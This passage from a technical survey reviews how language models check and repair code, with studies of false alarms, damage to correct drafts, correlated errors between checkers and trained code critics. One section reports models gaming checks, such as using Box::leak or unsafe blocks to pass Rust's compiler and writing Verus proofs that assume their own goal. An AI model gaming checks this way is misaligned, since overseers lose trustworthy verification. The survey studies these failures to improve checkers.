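Building summaries may not be worth the extra model calls when the checker reads short drafts. It makes more sense when a program is too long to fit in a prompt, or when a draft changes a few functions in a large program and the checker can reuse its summaries of the rest.

### Judging data flow and types

An NLForge verdict depends on many smaller judgements, such as whether one pointer can affect another or whether a certain line will run. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested judgements of this kind separately in *CoRe*. Their benchmark asks about three relations within a program:

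- A data dependency exists when the program computes one value from another, directly or through intermediate steps.
- A control dependency exists when a condition determines whether a line runs.
- Information flows from one variable to another if the first can influence the second through either kind of dependency.

The memory leak caused by an early return involves a control dependency, because the check for missing input determines whether the program reaches the line that frees the block.

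Xie and colleagues took 180 functions from programming-contest solutions, 60 each in C or C++, Java and Python. The functions were 21 to 100 lines long and called only library functions. A program proposed the correct answers, two researchers checked them by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The two researchers agreed 87.5% of the time, so these questions aren't always obvious even to people with years of experience in program analysis.

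In each of the resulting 12,553 questions, the model must decide whether a relation holds between two named parts of a function. If it does, the model must also give the chain of steps connecting them. In a harder task with 1,584 questions, the model gets one variable or line and must list everything that affects it. Ten models answered by reading the code, after seeing definitions and five to seven worked examples.

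On the yes-or-no part, most models had F1 scores between 68.9% and 92.56%. The F1 score combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of real relations that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The lower end of that range is weaker than it sounds. A model that always answered "yes" would get an F1 score of about 63%, because "yes" is correct for 46% of the questions, giving 46% precision and 100% recall. The best models did much better. Reasoning models generally outperformed the others, by 5.2% to 31.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall.

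Scores fell below 50% when models had to give the chain of steps or list every source. For many global constraints, a checker needs a skill similar to listing every source. Even if it can correctly answer whether line 90 uses the same stream as line 3, it has to find all the uses itself before it can accept a program. In the short STeP programs, the guardian mostly had to find repeated names, which is far easier than tracing influence through loops and branches, as the benchmark required. Pointers make the search harder, because two different names can refer to the same block.

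Asking models for the chain of steps also made them more likely to claim that a relation existed, which raised the number of false positives. Checkers that list their evidence before giving a verdict may have the same problem, because asking a model to explain a violation may encourage it to report one that isn't there. A safer prompt might ask for all uses, whether or not they break a rule.

Performance also dropped in longer functions, in functions with complicated branches and loops, and where dependencies didn't follow the order of the lines. In a loop, for example, a line near the bottom can change a value that a line near the top uses on the next pass. The gap between easy and hard cases reached 49.5%. These drops occurred within single functions of at most 100 lines, so a program's length is not the only obstacle to judging it. NLForge's summaries shorten the text a model must read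 at once, but the model must still deal with the loops inside each function.

Other work finds similar weaknesses. *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that when language models extract the statements that affect a chosen variable, they often leave out relevant statements or include irrelevant ones. In a checker, missing statements can hide a violation, and irrelevant ones can create a false alarm. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) found that models good at writing code were still poor at producing call graphs and tracing data flow. NLForge avoids part of this problem by building its call graph with an ordinary program.

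Types offer a cleaner test, because formal rules determine the answer. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) uses a benchmark called TF-Bench, which gives models Haskell functions and asks them to deduce each function's type. However, an ordinary type describes what a function accepts and returns, not how often the program may use a value, so success on this test would not guarantee that a model can apply an affine rule.

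Xie and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. Sonnet 4.6 missed few violations, which suggests that finding faults is no longer the main difficulty on programs like those in SV-COMP. Its many false alarms on data structures suggest that recognising a correct program is harder, because the model has to rule out every possible fault.

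## Sound code rejected and repairs that fail

In Li and Song's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected almost a quarter of the sound programs. In a two-model system, each such false alarm sends a sound draft to a corrector, which may break it. Even when the checker correctly rejects a draft, the corrector may leave the fault in place, create a new one or merely hide the old one from the checker.

### How often models reject correct code

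Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured false alarms on short Python functions. A false alarm is a correct program that the model rejects, which the paper calls a "false negative". The study used more than 700 tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval (164 problems introduced by Chen, Tworek and colleagues), MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written description, a correct solution and a buggy one. Five models read the description and one of the solutions, without running any code, and decided whether the solution met the description.

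The researchers tried three prompts. The shortest asked only for a verdict, the next also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for both and, if the verdict was negative, a corrected program. The table gives their false-alarm rates in that order.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% → 59% → 73% | 36% → 74% → 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% → 23% → 34% | 35% → 35% → 40% |
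| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% → 34% → 36% | 59% → 56% → 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 87% → 84% | 75% → 92% → 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 36% → 31% → 49% | 61% → 48% → 74% |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Asking for an explanation had mixed effects, but asking for both an explanation and a fix made every model reject more correct programs than it had with the shortest prompt, on all three benchmarks.

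The longer prompts also caught a few more bugs. On MBPP, GPT-4o missed 19 buggy programs with the shortest prompt and almost none with the longest, but its false alarms rose from 184 to 451. With the longest prompt, it rejected nearly every program, so a rejection was very weak evidence of a bug. If one draft in ten were faulty, only about 11% of the drafts it rejected would be faulty.

All three prompts ask for the verdict first, so a model that follows the order decides before writing any explanation. The request for an explanation must have changed the verdicts by itself, so these results don't show that careful reasoning makes a checker worse. The longest prompt gives further instructions only for a negative answer, which may suggest to the model that there is a fault to find. Asking for the evidence before the verdict could produce different results.

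Jin and Chen sorted the models' reasons for 4,190 false alarms. In 48%, the reason given was wrong logic or a missing step, often without an input that would show the error. Another 14% were based on an invented requirement, 13% on a supposed boundary mistake (such as "less than" where the code needed "at most"), and 12% on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

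Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because a description can be read in several ways and the reference solution follows only one. A checker for the affine rule doesn't have this problem, since the rule is the same for every program. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones.

Models can also be too lenient. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models judged whether programs satisfied properties such as memory safety. They missed 1,069 violations and raised only 148 false alarms. Of the 273 missed memory-safety violations, the models overlooked an unusual case in 186, and identified the problem but then rejected it in another 77. Whether a checker is too strict or too lenient therefore varies between tasks and prompts, so a team can't assume either without testing it.

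### Using the proposed fix to test the verdict

Jin and Chen propose a filter that uses a model's fix as evidence. When the model rejects code and supplies a corrected version, an ordinary program runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description.

- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the filter accepts the original.
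- If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix broke the program and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice. The rejection stands if this doesn't settle the matter.

With the longest prompt, the filter lowered the average false-alarm rate from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. The missed-violation rate rose by at most 2.5 percentage points.

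This is a large improvement, but the comparison overstates the filter's value. The correct solutions should already pass the benchmark's tests, so running those tests without any model would have raised hardly any false alarms. The filter would be more valuable where no trusted tests exist, but the experiment doesn't cover that case.

The filter could also overturn correct rejections when checking some global constraints. A STeP program that uses a stream twice can give the right outputs in simulation, and so can a repaired version that copies the stream. Because the two programs behave identically, the filter would overturn the rejection of the first. The same would happen with many memory leaks.

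### Damage to sound drafts

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) measured what happens when a model tries to fix contest submissions, typically about 40 lines long, whether or not they have a bug. The repair rate is the chance that one round turns an incorrect program into a correct one, and the damage rate is the chance that it turns a correct program into an incorrect one. Overall, the damage rate was at least as high as the repair rate. The two were similar when the model rewrote the whole file, but the damage rate was substantially higher when it made search-and-replace edits. Small edits are therefore not automatically safer, although Solvita had good results with patches.

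Even a much lower damage rate can cancel the benefit of repair when most drafts are sound, as the break-even formula predicts. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), a trained model wrote 945 programs, of which 69 failed to run. A corrective step repaired 14 of those (20%) but broke 13 of the 876 that had worked (1.5%), for a net gain of one program. Keeping the original whenever the correction made execution worse would have saved all 13. The guardian had no such safeguard and may also have corrupted some sound drafts.

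Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found the same problem outside programming. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, they asked four models to answer questions, review their answers and answer again, without outside information about whether they were right. Accuracy fell for every model. On maths problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89% after two rounds of review. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 76% to 38% after one round, probably because the wrong options looked plausible enough to switch to. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge their own reasoning.

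They also found that some earlier gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. One task was to write text that satisfied a set of constraints, and the constraints were explained better in the review prompt than in the original prompt. With the original prompt, review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the researchers put the better instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without review and 75.1 with it. The guardian experiment is open to the same objection because the guardian was given worked examples.

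Later studies found that the effect depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models on a logic problem called SAT, which requires setting variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. A proposed solution can be checked by going through the clauses, even when finding one is hard. A second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 76% to 94% without making any correct answer wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, the same model got 35% right at first, and its second pass changed more than a third of those correct answers to wrong ones. The affine rule is also easy to check, which is encouraging for a checker, although Stav and colleagues did not test code.

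Reasoning models can correct themselves before giving an answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that ordinary models often fail to correct errors in their own output, while reasoning models have little or no such blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" to an ordinary model's output nearly closed the gap, raising DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, compared with 91% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The ordinary models evidently had much of the ability to correct themselves but seldom used it.

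Other results suggest that models have a limited ability to correct their own work. *First Try Matters* (2025) studied eight reasoning models on maths problems and found that the final answer depends mostly on the first candidate answer in the chain of thought. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models tried to write new test questions under a set of rules, then reflected on their failures and tried again. Pass rates improved, but 85% of the new attempts that failed repeated the same kind of failure, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. A second check by the same model may therefore miss the errors that its first check missed.

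### Which faults models can repair

Even when a program really is faulty, repair often fails. Cai, Liu and colleagues gave three models 832 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects, in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026). Between 21% and 56% of the patches passed the developers' tests, depending on the model and setting.

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, break down repair results by type of error. They collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models, most of them small, wrote these programs in C, C++, Java and Rust for programming-contest problems. For part of this collection, the models received feedback after testing and could try again up to twice. The table shows the outcomes for some of the compilation errors.

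| Error | Error remained | Error removed, but tests failed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Undeclared function | 13.7% | 78.4% | 7.9% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Incompatible parameter types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Rust ownership or lifetime | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |

Nogueira and colleagues conclude that feedback reliably resolves simple errors such as missing imports but not structural ones such as incompatible types. They rely mainly on the last column, which also depends on the program's other errors. The first column better measures whether the model could repair the error itself. Missing imports remained after feedback a fifth of the time, so "reliably" is too strong. Type mismatches and ownership errors remained a third of the time. The researchers count undeclared functions among the errors whose repair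 depends on code elsewhere, but these were easier to remove than missing imports.

Errors that appeared only when the program ran were harder to repair. After feedback, about two-thirds of programs that read outside the bounds of an array still crashed or no longer compiled, and fewer than 5% passed all tests. About 3% of programs with runaway recursion passed all tests. In one out-of-bounds example, the code reads `dp[i-2]` when `i` is 1. A check on `i` prevents the crash, but the model must also work out what value the algorithm needs in that case.

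Better instructions reduce the differences in repair rates between error types but don't eliminate them. *SafeTrans* (2025), a system for translating C into Rust, gives the model advice and examples for each common error. It resolved more than 80% of errors of some types, including references to names that don't exist, but only about 55% of type mismatches.

Sometimes a fault persists because the model never edits the flagged code. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) studied models writing in SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems, with feedback from an exact checker. In 240 cases, an error remained after a round of feedback. The model had left the flagged code unchanged in 155 of these and changed it unsuccessfully in the other 85. For a global fault, leaving the flagged line alone isn't necessarily wrong, because the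 cause may be elsewhere.

### Why a global fault is harder to repair

Adding a missing import makes a name available and usually has no effect on what other lines may do. Repairing a global fault often does have such an effect. Consider this part of a C function, where other functions can read `saved`:

```
char *p = malloc(n);
if (keep) saved = p;
if (!ready) return;
use(p);
if (!keep) free(p);
```

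The program leaks the block if `keep` and `ready` are both false. The obvious repair, adding `free(p)` before the early return, stops the leak but leaves `saved` pointing to freed memory if `keep` is true and `ready` is false. This breaks a previously correct function in another file that reads `saved`. The right repair frees the block only if `keep` is false, and to find it the corrector needs information about where else the program stores the pointer.

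*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a real bug with a similar structure. A program reads the fields of a message one after another, and each read removes bytes from a buffer. The correct repair was a single check, before the program reads a status field, that at least two bytes remain. A model instead added six checks. One skips the preceding time field when the message is too short but leaves its bytes in the buffer, so the program reads part of the time as the status. The tests still passed because none included a message cut short at that point.

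Liu and colleagues point out that Rust's compiler reports an ownership error where the violation occurs, which may be far from the decision that caused it. Its suggested fixes, such as copying a value, are meant to make the code compile and may not suit the program's structure. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to change as little as possible, which protects correct code from unnecessary edits. But a minimal edit at the reported line can still be wrong if the fault began elsewhere.

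### Repairs that satisfy the rule in form only

A corrector can also satisfy the checker without serving the rule's purpose. In the Rust example from Liu and colleagues, the proper repair is to make the list own its text. According to the paper, models whose simple patches fail often resort instead to `Box::leak` or unsafe blocks. Either change can make the program compile, but `Box::leak` leaks memory by keeping each piece of text until the program ends. Unsafe blocks allow code to use raw pointers, which the borrow checker does not track, so they can bring back the errors Rust was designed to prevent.

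Copying a value is a milder workaround and often a legitimate repair. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) puts pervasive copying "to appease the borrow checker" at the bottom level of its ownership scale, along with occasional use of unsafe code. Copying can also change what a program does. If two parts of a program should share a list but a repair gives one of them a copy, items added by one part won't appear in the other's list. The compiler accepts the result because it breaks no ownership rule.

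AdaTrans, the system that Liu and colleagues built, tries to steer the model away from such workarounds. It makes up to 20 attempts to translate a C program into Rust. After each attempt, it compiles the code and, if that succeeds, runs two or three example tests. It then chooses its next step according to the type of failure:

- For syntax and simple type errors, it asks for a precise correction at a low temperature (0.1).
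- For ownership errors, it looks up the compiler's error code in a table, which supplies a repair prompt and an extract from Rust's documentation. The prompt directs the model towards safe changes, such as giving a value a different owner. The temperature is 0.5.
- For wrong outputs and crashes, it asks the model to reconsider the algorithm at a high temperature (1.2).

If the same type of failure occurs more than three times in a row, AdaTrans discards the draft and translates the C program afresh.

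The researchers tested AdaTrans on 104 contest problems with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. On average, 95.5% of the final programs compiled and 81.1% also passed a larger set of tests. Generating twenty independent translations of each problem, without repair, solved 61.5% of the problems. A simplified version of AdaTrans used generic prompts and stopped as soon as the code compiled. It produced compiling code for 96.8% of the problems but solved only 46.8%, so about half of the programs that compiled were wrong.

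The evidence that AdaTrans prevents unsafe workarounds is much weaker. Only 1.19% of its successful programs contained an unsafe block, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ownership prompts. But GPT-4o mini had a rate of 1.05% without AdaTrans, so there were almost no unsafe blocks to prevent. AdaTrans does far better than c2rust, a conventional translator that carries C's pointers over into Rust and put unsafe blocks in every file. However, the GPT-4o mini figure comes from first attempts, while the claim is about models that have already failed to satisfy the compiler. A better test would count unsafe blocks in the same repair loop with and without the ownership prompts, but the published safety comparison doesn't include this test.

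Restarting from a new translation may be as important as the prompts. On one problem, the first translation used global variables that required unsafe blocks, and several repairs failed to fix its type errors. AdaTrans restarted twice, and the second new translation used neither globals nor unsafe code. One more repair made it correct. None of 200 independent translations had solved the problem. In a single run over all 104 problems, AdaTrans solved 84.6% with restarts and 67.3% without them.

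Repairs can also pass checks that run after compilation and still change what the program was meant to do. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AkiraRust*, studied Rust programs with memory misuse and similar faults, which a tool called Miri detects by running the programs. GPT-5's repairs passed Miri 75% of the time, but general-purpose models working alone typically preserved the intended behaviour in only 25–50% of cases. For example, if a program allocates a block with one memory alignment and releases it with another, changing either value makes them agree, but the right choice depends on what the programmer intended. AkiraRust also tests behaviour, and returns to an earlier version when the code gets worse. It preserved the intended behaviour in about 92% of cases. However, a model wrote the tests behind these behaviour figures, and its verdicts were only 85% accurate.

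The clearest examples come from Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. Its `assume` statement makes Verus accept a fact without proof. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a model-written proof that assumes the property it was supposed to prove, and Verus accepts it. *TLA-Verus* (2026) blocks this with an ordinary program that rejects any answer containing an `assume` or similar marker absent from the original task. A similar program could reject new unsafe blocks or calls to `Box::leak`, but it could not determine whether a new copy of a list was harmless or left two parts of the program with separate lists when they needed to share one.

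## Choosing and training the checker

An ordinary program can reject every new unsafe block, but it can't tell whether a copied list still serves its purpose. A language model has to make that judgement, and the easiest one to use is the generator with a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues did this, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both proposer and guardian. But a model reviewing its own program may overlook the same faults it overlooked while writing it.

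### Shared errors between models

Suppose two models read a faulty program, and each misses the fault 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same faults, both miss it 20% of the time, and a second reading achieves nothing. Most pairs probably lie somewhere in between. When both models have the same miss rate m and their misses have a correlation of κ, the share of faults that gets past both is

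$$m^2 + \kappa\, m(1-m).$$

With m = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, 12% of faults escape both models. Each model catches 80% of all faults but only 40% of those the other misses. The 40% figure applies when the generator has already checked its own draft, as reasoning models often do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. It used published answers from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed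 more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

These percentages can't be used directly in the formula, because they don't show how often both models were wrong. Random choice is also an easy baseline to exceed, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If the answer key contains an error, two good models can appear to share a mistake when both are right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure closer to κ. For simple right-or-wrong verdicts, it reduces to

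$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would match on 68% of items by chance (0.64 + 0.04). If they match on 84%, κ is 0.5, as in the example above.

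Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Using a checker from a different developer therefore helps less as models improve, at least on multiple-choice questions.

They also asked nine models to mark written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. This is a correlation, so similarity may not be the cause. Neither study tested models on code.

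### The same model or a different one

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested the choice of checker more directly, using 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and nine kinds of problem, including Sudoku and 3SAT, a form of the SAT problem. One model proposed a solution to each problem, and a checker reasoned in writing before accepting or rejecting it. The researchers then calculated how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept producing new solutions until the checker accepted one.

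With unlimited attempts, final accuracy approaches the share of accepted solutions that are correct. In the notation of the earlier formula, where v is the share of faulty drafts, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, this share is

$$\frac{(1-v)(1-f)}{(1-v)(1-f) + v(1-d)}.$$

With the example checker (d = 0.8, f = 0.1), a generator that gets 30% of drafts wrong would reach 91.3% success if flagged drafts were replaced until one passed, compared with 84.7% if each flagged draft were replaced only once. As before, the gain is smaller if failures cluster on the same tasks. Lu and colleagues also ran the procedure with up to ten attempts for 144 pairs of models, and the gains they calculated predicted the actual gains well.

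Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a checker from a different family. Stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or closely related models, but slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to a bias towards familiar reasoning. They also found signs of self-checking, such as "wait" or "let me check", in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has therefore usually checked a wrong answer once before giving it, so the errors left for a second check by the same model are the ones it is worst at detecting.

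A checker from another model family still has to be good at checking. In the contest-programming study by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5's drafts improved more with review by Opus 4.7 than with self-review, but Opus 4.7's drafts got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them. A team choosing a checker needs to test it with the drafting model on the team's own drafts.

The gain also depends on the kind of task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, 3SAT and mathematics than on questions of fact. A reader can check a Sudoku by going through its rows, columns and boxes, but checking a fact requires knowing it. A program, like a Sudoku, can be checked against the affine rule without knowing outside facts.

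### Self-checking in graph colouring and planning

Graph colouring is a simple example of a global constraint. The task is to give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. No single colour is wrong by itself, and a short program can check a finished answer by going through the connections. Planning is similar, because whether an action's preconditions are met depends on the actions before it. In Blocksworld, a standard block-stacking puzzle, a hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it.

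In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran the same correction loop on such tasks with two checkers, GPT-4 itself and an exact checker. GPT-4 proposed an answer, the checker judged it, and GPT-4 tried again with the history of attempts and criticisms in its prompt. The researchers also gave GPT-4 up to 15 fresh attempts without feedback, stopping when the exact checker accepted one. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names, and the Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that equals 24.

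| Task (100 problems each) | One attempt | Loop, GPT-4 as checker | Loop, exact checker names first error | 15 fresh attempts, exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |

In a separate test of its verdicts on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 357 of 382 wrong answers and 113 of 118 correct ones. Because it rejected both at about the same rate, its verdicts were essentially uninformative. In the loop, such a checker sends nearly every correct colouring back for another attempt, and the later attempts were worse. Its criticisms often mentioned connections that did not exist. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones, which was accurate enough to improve the result.

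Stechly and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback added little, and that most of the gain came from making many guesses with a reliable checker. The graph colouring results support this, but the Blocksworld results don't. In Blocksworld, the loop reached 60% when the exact checker's feedback was only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when the feedback included the first error. With 100 problems, that difference is too large to be luck.

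### How newer models do on these tests

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from self-checking. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, the loop raised success on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority vote over five critiques raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the same loop reached with an exact checker. The gap between single self-critiques and the exact checker was wider on problems with up to seven blocks, where they reached 79.5% and 92.7% respectively.

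The wording of the critique prompt made most of the difference. The full prompt gives the rules of the puzzle and tells the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them and write out the resulting state. On a validation set with up to seven blocks, where first attempts succeeded about 56% of the time, the researchers removed these parts one after another:

| Critique prompt | Success after ten rounds |
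|---|---|
| Rules, three-step procedure and "verify each action" | 79.5% |
| Without the rules | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 64.0% |
| Only a general request to reason about the plan | 57.5% |

Simply asking the model to think about whether the plan was right therefore achieved almost nothing. A comparable prompt for the affine rule would tell the checker to go through the program line by line and keep a written count for each stream. The guardian's demonstrations instead put the corrected program before the explanation.

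The remaining errors were also of a different kind. Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely rejected a correct plan and mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. More rounds can't fix these errors because the loop stops at the first acceptance.

With a reasoning model, both kinds of error almost disappear on short plans. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested models on judging plans from PlanBench, a standard collection of planning problems. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and rejected about a third of the valid plans. GPT-5, at its low reasoning setting, was right 99.6% of the time and rejected only 0.35% of the valid plans. When GPT-5 instead translated each plan into a formal model for an exact tool to check, accuracy fell to 95.9%, and about 7% of the translations produced no verdict. The exact tool makes no errors of its own, but it checks only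 the translation, which can be wrong.

Graph colouring shows a similar improvement, although the evidence comes from solving problems, not checking answers. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) tested reasoning models on 500 eight-point networks to be coloured with four colours, five times each. At high effort, OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini made no errors in 2,500 attempts. When the prompt described the same problems as friends choosing shirt colours, o3-mini made two errors and Grok 3 Mini made five.

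Other models did worse, and most of their errors were claims that a solvable problem was impossible. Invented connections explain many of these errors. In 33 of 39 such errors by DeepSeek-R1, the verdict would have been correct if the invented connections were real, but this was true of only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at low effort. A code checker that invents a second use of a stream would raise a false alarm in the same way, so it helps to make the checker quote the line for each use it reports.

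Models have also become strong planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all meaningful names. GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the valid plans had several hundred steps, so current models can track a changing state for much longer than GPT-4 could.

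Results vary between models and with the size of the problem. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), four models failed most problems that needed only 2 to 30 actions, usually because they chose an action whose preconditions did not hold. The paper recommends exact validators that block such actions. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle, including graph colouring, and found that accuracy often dropped abruptly once a puzzle passed a certain size. A checker that is nearly perfect on short programs may therefore be less accurate on long ones.

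### Training a critic on planted and natural bugs

A developer can train a model to review code instead of prompting a general one. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in June 2024. For much of its training, people inserted subtle bugs into programs that a model had written, then described each bug as a reviewer would. People also compared different critiques of the same program, and training rewarded the model for writing the kind they preferred. OpenAI tested CriticGPT on both inserted bugs and bugs that models had made themselves.

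A trainer who plants a bug knows exactly what the critic should find. Natural bugs are closer to what the critic will encounter in use, but someone has to find them first, and programs with unnoticed bugs are labeled correct in the training data. Violations of many global constraints are easy to plant. For example, deleting one Copy from a correct STeP program usually leaves a stream with two uses, and an exact checker can confirm the violation.

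A critic that reports more problems finds more real bugs but also reports more bugs that don't exist. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this balance after training by generating several critiques and choosing among them with a larger or smaller bonus for the number of problems listed.

The best balance depends on what each outcome costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's later code reviewer and give a formula for the value of a comment. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its expected value is

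$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,A,$$

where S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking the comment and A is the extra cost of a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a fault that would cost an hour is worth making if p exceeds about 21%. If the fault would cost only 10 minutes, p must exceed 75%. When a corrector acts on the comment automatically, A also includes any damage from a needless rewrite.

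### Code reviewers in daily use

According to Trębacz and colleagues, CriticGPT influenced their methods but suited simpler tasks and was not practical to deploy. Their reviewer, which OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, can read the whole repository and run code. Many earlier reviewers received only the changed lines, which is fast but hides conflicts with unchanged functions. Giving GPT-5 repository access and code execution helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further.

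OpenAI chose to miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so this is also a test of self-checking. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on the model's own work. But these rates cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they don't reflect errors that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing.

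In a second experiment, the researchers measured how many faults that people had confirmed the reviewer could find with different reasoning budgets. It found many even with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used. However, it consistently found fewer in model-written code than in human-written code, and the gap grew as the budget shrank. This could happen because the reviewer shares the generator's errors, or because the faults in the model's code are subtler. An earlier version of the reviewer had found the faults, so the test leaves out any that both versions miss.

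OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, uses two kinds of checker. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes a small trained critic that scores an agent's work before the agent submits any code. A low score can stop the run or trigger a new attempt, but the critic doesn't correct the work itself. After the agent submits a change, a separate review bot comments on it, and another agent runs the software to test it.

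Over six months the bot published more than 1,000 reviews in one of the company's repositories, and the average time to accept a change fell by 58%. The company's quality figures are less informative. A language model decided which suggestions had made it into the final code, and a review with no suggestions counted as perfectly precise. Recall was the bot's share of all the suggestions that authors adopted, so faults that both the bot and people missed did not lower it.

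### Using a verifier to train the generator

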